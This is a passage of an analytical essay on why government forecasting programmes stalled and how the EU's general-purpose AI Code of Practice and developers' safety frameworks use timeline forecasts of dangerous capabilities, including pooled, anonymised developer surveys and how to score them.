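The most contentious proposal was to require analysts to read the forecasts. Some of the forecasting specialists and officials who advised Ciocca and colleagues wanted analysts to include the platform's forecast in their reports. Many interviewees thought this too rigid and preferred to let analysts ignore the forecast unless they disagreed with it, in which case they would have to explain why.

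This is a reasonable compromise, and it would have made forecasts a required part of a procedure instead of optional reading for analysts. It would work only if analysts gave numbers too. If the platform's forecast is 56% and an analyst privately believes 80%, she can write "likely" under the 2015 standards, and so could someone who agreed with the platform. Officials would never see this disagreement, which may be the most useful thing they could learn.

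On average, the interviewees gave a 74% chance that the American government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. This forecast would be hard to score because nobody appears to have defined "adopt". INFER was already running with government backing when the report came out in June 2022, and that might have counted as adoption straight away. If adoption means lasting use by officials, the end of RAND's initiative is a bad sign, although the ten years run until 2032.

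*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends that intelligence agencies add forecasting to their existing methods rather than replace them. This should reassure analysts who fear for their jobs or standing. It also requires less of the agencies, since they can add a probability to a report without changing any decisions.

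### Documented reasons and guesses

Political embarrassment ended the Policy Analysis Market, and everyone could see it happen. Explanations for the later closures rest on much thinner evidence.

*Keeping Score*, a 2021 report by Horowitz, Ciocca and others, gives three reasons why government forecasting programmes struggled to move from research into use, and Ciocca and colleagues repeat them. First, some programmes advanced the science of forecasting but never worked out who would use the results. Second, better forecasts are less tangible than a stealth aircraft, so officials find it harder to see what they are paying for. Third, research agencies stop funding a method once it works, while the departments that might use it want a finished product. People in the defence department call this gap "the valley of death".

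The lack of a user is the most convincing of these explanations, because it fits what happened to Gleangen at Google. Funding was lacking too, but that may be because no leader wanted the tool, since departments find money for tools their leaders badly want.

The people who offer these explanations support government forecasting. Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania centre that published both reports, had campaigned for a new platform, and Open Philanthropy paid for the 2022 report. Advocates have reason to prefer explanations based on problems that a better design could fix over the possibility that officials gain little from the forecasts.

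There is some second-hand evidence that senior staff resist forecasting tournaments. According to a summary of Tetlock's talk *Superforecasting* (2015), senior intelligence officials opposed IARPA's tournament and younger colleagues pushed it through. Hanson's theory predicts this resistance, because senior people have the most standing to lose. But the summary doesn't give the officials' reasons, which could have included cost or secrecy, and they failed to stop the tournament.

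It is well documented that analysts got no career reward for forecasting, but not what effect this had. Taking part was voluntary in both IARPA's market and Cosmic Bazaar, and an analyst whose promotion depends on written reports has little reason to spend an hour a day on forecasts. Ciocca and colleagues asked officials whether participation or accuracy should count in performance reviews, but counting either one is not among the report's six main recommendations. Rewarding accuracy could also lead analysts who fear a bad score to avoid difficult questions or copy the crowd.

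Fear of leaks clearly affected how governments designed their platforms, but there is no good evidence that it closed any of them. Governments can use secret information on a classified platform, but this excludes most potential forecasters, while a public platform has plenty of forecasters but can't be used for questions that would reveal what the government is worried about. Officials told Ciocca and colleagues that they wanted both kinds, and some warned that their coworkers trust classified information too much.

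Any explanation of why RAND's initiative ended is a guess. It may have run out of money, had too few readers or looked expensive once AI systems could produce a forecast for a few dollars. Its end is therefore weak evidence for either of the main theories about why institutions neglect forecasts.

Mandel argues for spending more on forecasting. Intelligence failures can cost billions or even trillions of dollars, he says, so even small gains in accuracy would justify programmes that cost millions. If a failure would cost $10 billion, for example, a $5 million programme pays for itself by making that failure 0.05 percentage points less likely. The arithmetic is sound, but a better forecast prevents a failure only if someone acts on it, so even an inexpensive programme may be a waste without a committed reader.

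### AI forecasters in government

Mantic, which makes AI forecasters, "has also worked for the British government", according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. The report doesn't say which department hired Mantic, what it asked, how much it paid or whether the work concerned AI risk. On this evidence, Mantic's work belongs to the second of the four degrees of adoption, forecasts that an institution pays for. The report gives no sign that anyone changed a decision because of the forecasts.

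Mantic also gives a large American company likely scenarios for how regulation in its industry will develop. A government department could use the same service to ask how companies or other countries might respond to a proposed AI rule. But the answers would be conditional forecasts, and AI systems have done worse on these than on ordinary questions.

AI forecasters could solve some of the practical problems of the earlier platforms. An official can ask her own question privately and get an answer in minutes, without having to interest a volunteer crowd or persuade analysts to spend time on forecasting. Toby Shevlane, Mantic's co-founder, says the best systems can also propose questions, which might help with dangers that nobody has thought to ask about.

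Secrecy would remain a problem, because a department would need to either trust the system with its documents or accept forecasts based only on public information. Private forecasts are also easy to ignore, because the National Intelligence Council or a parliamentary committee can't ask a minister why she disregarded a forecast that nobody else saw.

Rivalry between countries may encourage governments to buy these systems anyway. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, told AFP he was "a little bit scared" that Russia or China might have better ones. He sells such a system, but intelligence agencies have often adopted new methods because they feared that rivals had better ones.

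The British government has also used scenarios for its own AI policy. In July 2026 its Government Office for Science described five ways AI might develop over the next four years, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). They range from slower progress and less disruption than expected to rapid progress with large economic effects. Officials can check whether a policy would work in all five without first agreeing on which is most likely.

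Officials need probabilities when preparations for one scenario are expensive. Suppose a programme costs £100 million and would save £2 billion if AI progress takes off, but nothing otherwise. It is worth funding if the chance of that scenario is above 5%. A pooled forecast could change this decision, since an estimate of 15% would justify the programme and an estimate of 1% would not. But forecasters' records are weakest on this kind of question, because most panels have underestimated how fast AI would improve.

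## Forecasts in AI rules and developers' safety frameworks

Britain's scenarios help officials prepare for AI progress, while the European Union asks AI developers to forecast the progress of their own models. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to estimating when their models will reach a higher level of risk, and may use pooled forecasts for these estimates.

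### Who has to follow the Code

The Code is not legally binding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act until European technical standards take effect, in August 2027 or later. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can also show compliance in other ways. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. A developer that doesn't sign the Code still has those duties but doesn't have to produce the Code's forecasts.

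By February 2026 the Code had 29 signatories, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a briefing on EU regulation. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had not signed. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such developers, so any forecasting exercise under the chapter would be small.

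### An estimate with a date

The chapter relies on systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk that a developer defines in advance for its models. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes such tiers as categories of expected harm, each with safeguards that the developer has chosen beforehand. The Code's tiers must instead describe what a model can do, though a developer may add risk estimates. They must be measurable, and at least one must be above the tier the model has reached. For example, a developer might define one tier for models that help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus and a higher one for models that help a beginner do it.

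Measure 1.1 covers the document in which a developer explains how it manages these risks. For each risk that has tiers, the document must estimate when the developer expects one of its models to exceed the "highest systemic risk tier already reached", as worded in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Code. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory must therefore give at least four estimates, with the assumptions and uncertainties behind each.

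Developers must produce the estimates, and they "may take into account aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". It isn't clear whether the last four words apply to the whole list or only to "other estimates". If they apply to the whole list, the passage is about joint exercises between developers. Even then, the measure doesn't stop a developer from also consulting Metaculus or a panel such as LEAP.

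The estimates may be "time ranges or probability distributions", but distributions are easier to check. If a developer gives a 30% chance by the end of 2027 and a 70% chance by the end of 2028, others can score both forecasts. A developer that writes only "between 2027 and 2029" hasn't said how likely the date is to fall outside that range.

### Forecasts elsewhere in the Code

Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather suitable model-independent information about a risk. The suggested methods include expert panels and "forecasting of general trends", such as trends in algorithmic efficiency, computing power, data and energy use. Signatories can choose among the methods, so they could comply without commissioning a forecast.

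Two other measures give forecasts more influence. Measure 4.1 requires developers to leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after testing and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer that has repeatedly been surprised by its own models should therefore leave a wider margin, which it can only set properly if it tracks how accurate its assessments turn out to be.

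Measure 4.2 of the Code applies when a risk is acceptable now but will foreseeably become unacceptable soon. Before proceeding, the developer must act to keep the risk acceptable, for example by adding safeguards or restricting access. A forecast can therefore change what a developer does. But the Code doesn't define "soon" or give a probability at which something becomes foreseeable, so the developer decides when the rule applies.

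This also gives developers a reason to predict late dates. A company that expects to reach its next tier in four months may have to pay for safeguards immediately, but probably won't if it expects to take two years. But a developer that wants to impress investors may prefer to predict an early date.

Developers risk little if their forecasts are wrong. Under one of the Code's recitals, the AI Office will treat information about future developments as "subject to change". This is sensible, since punishing honest mistakes would encourage vague answers, but it also means that careless or evasive estimates carry no penalty unless someone scores them.

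### The meeting of 27 March 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT and runs LEAP, briefed a meeting of the Code's signatories on 27 March 2026. The idea was for developers to answer a common set of questions twice a year. Their answers would be pooled and anonymised, giving each developer an aggregate forecast it could take into account under Measure 1.1. The signatories asked about frequency and compliance.

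Twice a year is more often than the Code otherwise requires, since developers must reassess their safety documents at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think the documents are out of date. But AI can change a lot in six months. One new model doubled METR's record while a LEAP survey was still open. A survey every six months would be more useful if developers could also update their answers whenever they finished training a major model.

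The Code's wording suggests that a developer can use a pooled forecast to support its own estimate but not to replace it. Each signatory has to say when it will pass the highest tier its own models have reached, and the median answer of ten companies doesn't provide that date. A developer a year ahead of its rivals should give an earlier date than the pool.

If the AI Office questioned every developer whose estimate was far from the pooled median, developers would learn to report estimates close to it. This would resemble the herding in the models of career concerns, and the next pooled forecast would contain less information. The Office could avoid some of this by asking every developer to explain its estimate, even if it is close to the median.

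### Why the questions have to be common

Developers can't simply pool the estimates they already make, because each company writes its own tiers. Suppose two developers expect identical progress, but one's next tier starts when a model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks and the other's starts at 80%. The first might expect to reach its next tier in 2027 and the second in 2028. The average of the two dates wouldn't be a forecast for either tier.

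Martino Lena (2026) makes a broader version of this complaint in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, arguing that the Office has to enforce the rules using definitions it has little power over and can't easily compare. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers' choices visible without dictating them. Common forecasting questions would need something stricter, because every developer would have to answer about the same test and the same score.

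The questions would also have to specify whose model they concern. If five developers each give a 20% chance that their own model will pass a given test by the end of the year, the mean is 20%. The chance that at least one of the models passes is 67% if the developers' progress is independent, and 20% if they all succeed or fail together. A regulator preparing for the first dangerous model needs the chance that at least one passes, so it should ask developers directly how likely it is that any company's model will pass.

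Forecasts of capabilities are easier to score than forecasts of harm. If developers forecast a disaster and then prevent it, their forecast looks wrong. Adding safeguards doesn't change whether the underlying model can pass a test, so a capability forecast remains fairly easy to score after developers have acted on it. They could still change the outcome by delaying the model or the test.

### What anonymity protects

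A developer's honest forecast might reveal that it has nearly finished a much better model. Rivals could then speed up their own work, and investors could trade on the news. Anonymity reduces this risk and also lets a company admit without publicity that a dangerous capability is close. A pool of anonymous forecasts could therefore be better informed than any public panel.

With so few developers, however, a pooled forecast can still reveal individual answers. Suppose five developers answer and the organisers publish a mean of 20%. Six months later a sixth developer joins and the mean rises to 25%. If the other five haven't changed their answers, anyone can work out that the newcomer said 50%, because the total has risen from 100 points to 150. Publishing the median would reveal less than the mean, while publishing the full range would reveal more, since people would try to guess who gave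 a single answer of 90%.

Anonymity from the AI Office is harder to justify. Signatories already have to give the Office unredacted copies of their safety documents, including their timeline estimates, within five business days of confirming the documents. EU law protects the confidentiality of these submissions. Hiding survey answers from the Office would therefore mainly protect developers whose answers differed from what they had told the Office.

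Even an anonymous result could reveal such differences. If every developer's document gave 2028 or later for a common milestone and the survey's pooled median was early 2027, at least half of the developers must have given the survey an earlier date than the one in their document. The Office wouldn't know which developers had done so, but it would know that the official estimates put the milestone too late.

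Complete anonymity also prevents anyone from seeing who forecasts well. In the IARPA experiments, giving more weight to people with good records made pooled forecasts more accurate. An organiser could keep this benefit by giving each developer a permanent code number, keeping the list of names private and telling each company its own score. The public would see the pooled forecast and its track record but couldn't hold any one company responsible for a misleading answer.

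### Ten developers are not ten independent forecasters

Developers read the same papers, hire from one another and train broadly similar models, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is r, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With ten developers and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1.8. With fifteen it is still only 1.9, and no number of developers would bring it to more than two.

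The formula accounts for random errors but not for shared incentives. If every developer would rather report a late date, averaging the dates won't correct the bias. Using the median limits the effect of one company that gives an absurd answer to avoid attention, but not the effect of ten companies that each report a date slightly later than they expect.

It would help to put the same questions to forecasters with different interests, such as LEAP's experts, superforecasters and an AI forecasting system. Suppose developers gave a 60% chance that some model would pass a test within a year, and outsiders gave 30%. The gap could reflect inside knowledge or corporate optimism. After a few rounds of resolved questions, the organisers could see which explanation was better. In the XPT and LEAP, outsiders mostly underestimated progress, so developers may well have the better record on capabilities.

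Who submits each company's forecast also matters. A compliance manager answering alone would probably choose a number that is easy to defend. A company could instead ask a few dozen researchers for private forecasts and submit the median, or use an internal market like the one Anthropic launched. Either approach would reduce the influence of any one employee's worries about how the answer looks, though the forecasters would all still work for the same company.

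### Scoring dates

Forecasts of when something will happen are easy to score if developers give a probability for each of several deadlines. In this example, a model first passes the test ten months after the survey.

| | Within 6 months | Within 12 months | Within 18 months | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 10% | 30% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Developer B | 20% | 60% | 80% | 0.08 |
| Outcome | No | Yes | Yes | |

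Developer B did slightly worse on the first deadline, because its higher figure was further from the truth, but much better on the other two. All three results depend on one event, so they are weaker evidence of skill than results from three separate questions would be. With a handful of questions in each round, it would take years to show that one developer forecasts better than another. It would take less time to check whether the whole pool tends to predict events too late.

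Someone other than the developer should decide how forecast questions resolve. A company that predicts a test result, runs the test and interprets the result can make its forecast come true by testing late or by finding the result inconclusive. The Code already requires signatories to give independent evaluators adequate access to their most capable models on the market, and these evaluators could resolve the questions. Questions about unreleased models would be harder to resolve, because the evaluators may not have access to those models.

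The AI Office could begin scoring developers' forecasts without a new survey. It receives each signatory's timeline estimates and a report on each model before release, and signatories have to keep detailed records for ten years. An official could compare the estimates from 2026 with the companies' later reports to see which tiers they had reached and by what date. This would show whether a developer is regularly surprised by its own models, which it is supposed to consider under Measure 4.1 when setting a safety margin.

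### What the AI Office has done since

The AI Office does not appear to have announced a decision on the twice-yearly survey. The signatories' taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes discussions of copyright, monitoring models after release and "marginal-risk" clauses. Neither it nor CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* mentions pooled forecasts, but both accounts are short, so the subject may have come up without being recorded. Officials may also be working on it elsewhere.

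Marginal-risk clauses let a developer change its approach to safety if competitors release models that may be unsafe. The AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with suitable safeguards. Pooled forecasts could make developers more tempted to use them. A developer that learned its rivals expected to reach a dangerous capability within six months might argue that holding back would achieve nothing. But the clauses concern what competitors release, and a forecast that competitors will soon have a capability is a much weaker reason for using them.

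The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq reports that the safety requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. A regulator with new powers can reasonably start with these topics, which are more urgent than timeline estimates.

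In October the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets another part of the Code in detail. It gives companies a checklist for dividing responsibility between people who own a risk, oversee it, monitor it and provide assurance about it. Similar guidance on Measure 1.1 could include instructions for developers to attach probabilities to their estimated dates and to name the person responsible for checking last year's estimates.

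The Office may also have lacked people to use the forecasts. When the Code came out, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with strong technical records. By November 2026 the Office had given an advisory body an overview of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), so it was at least following the subject. The overview covered what had already happened, but the people who wrote it would be obvious readers for forecasts.

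Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. When officials receive a forecast, they can verify the facts behind it, such as how much computing power a developer has ordered, but they can't check the forecast itself until its date arrives.

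### Developers' own safety frameworks

Several developers wrote safety frameworks before the Code existed, and some included forecasts. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 assigned an internal team to evaluate and forecast risks so that the company would have time to prepare. It limited deployment and required stricter security for models that reached a "high" level of risk, measured before safeguards, or that the company forecast would reach it. A forecast could therefore trigger restrictions set in advance. But the framework did not specify how likely a model had to be to reach that level, and OpenAI's own staff made the forecast.

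Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required staff who tested a model thoroughly to also forecast, informally, whether further training and better prompting would improve its results before the next round of tests. The forecast helped them decide whether the model was far enough below a danger threshold, since a model that was safe when tested might not be safe three months later.

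Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 dealt with the same gap by using a buffer. The company would design its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, and it aimed to run them each time the effective computing power used in training had grown sixfold and after every three months of further tuning. The size of such a buffer depends on an implicit forecast of how much scores can rise between tests. If a score of 80 marks the danger level and scores can rise by 10 points between tests, the alarm should sound at 70. If they can rise by 25, it should sound at 55.

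None of these three documents required the company to pool outsiders' forecasts or to publish scores for its own forecasts. All three companies have since revised them, so they show how a forecast can enter a safety framework, not what binds each company now. As signatories of the Code, all three have also promised to give the AI Office the timeline estimates it calls for. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out in July 2026 how its safety work fits the Code.

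A developer's public framework may leave these estimates out, because the Code requires developers to publish only high-level summaries, and only when publication is needed to reduce risks. The lack of a date on a company's website is therefore poor evidence that the company hasn't made an estimate, and outsiders can't tell how good an unpublished estimate is.

### The International AI Safety Report

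Governments also get a shared assessment of AI from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the report, progress up to 2030 is uncertain, and capabilities could level off, keep improving at the current rate or improve much faster. Like Britain's scenarios, these possibilities let officials from different countries prepare without first agreeing on a probability, and they avoid much of the dispute over whether estimates of catastrophe belong in policy. The report does not require governments to act, so it is at the first of the four degrees of adoption.

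| Use of forecasts | Pooled across organisations? | Degree of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*: possible progress to 2030 | Written by many experts, but not a pooled probability | Read |
| Code, Measure 3.1: general trends | Optional | Read, or paid for if the developer commissions them |
| Code, Measure 1.1: aggregate forecasts | Yes, but using them is optional | Read, or paid for |
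| Code, Measure 1.1: a developer's own timeline | Not necessarily | Required by a procedure |
| Anthropic's 2024 policy: changes before the next test | No | Required by a procedure |
| Google DeepMind's 2024 framework: warning buffer | No | Required by a procedure, though only implicitly |
| OpenAI's 2023 framework: reaching "high" risk | No | Able to change a decision, but with no stated probability |

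In these documents, the forecasts that most affect decisions come from the developer's own staff, while consulting pooled forecasts is optional. A developer could tie its decisions to a pooled forecast that includes its own without any change to the Code. For example, its framework could require it to finish the safeguards for the next tier before training a larger model if the pooled forecast gives more than a 20% chance that some model will pass a named test within six months. One company could hardly avoid the rule by lowering its own forecast, because the pool would use the median. But the rule would give the companies in the pool a stronger shared reason to forecast low, so it would work better if the pool also included outside forecasters.
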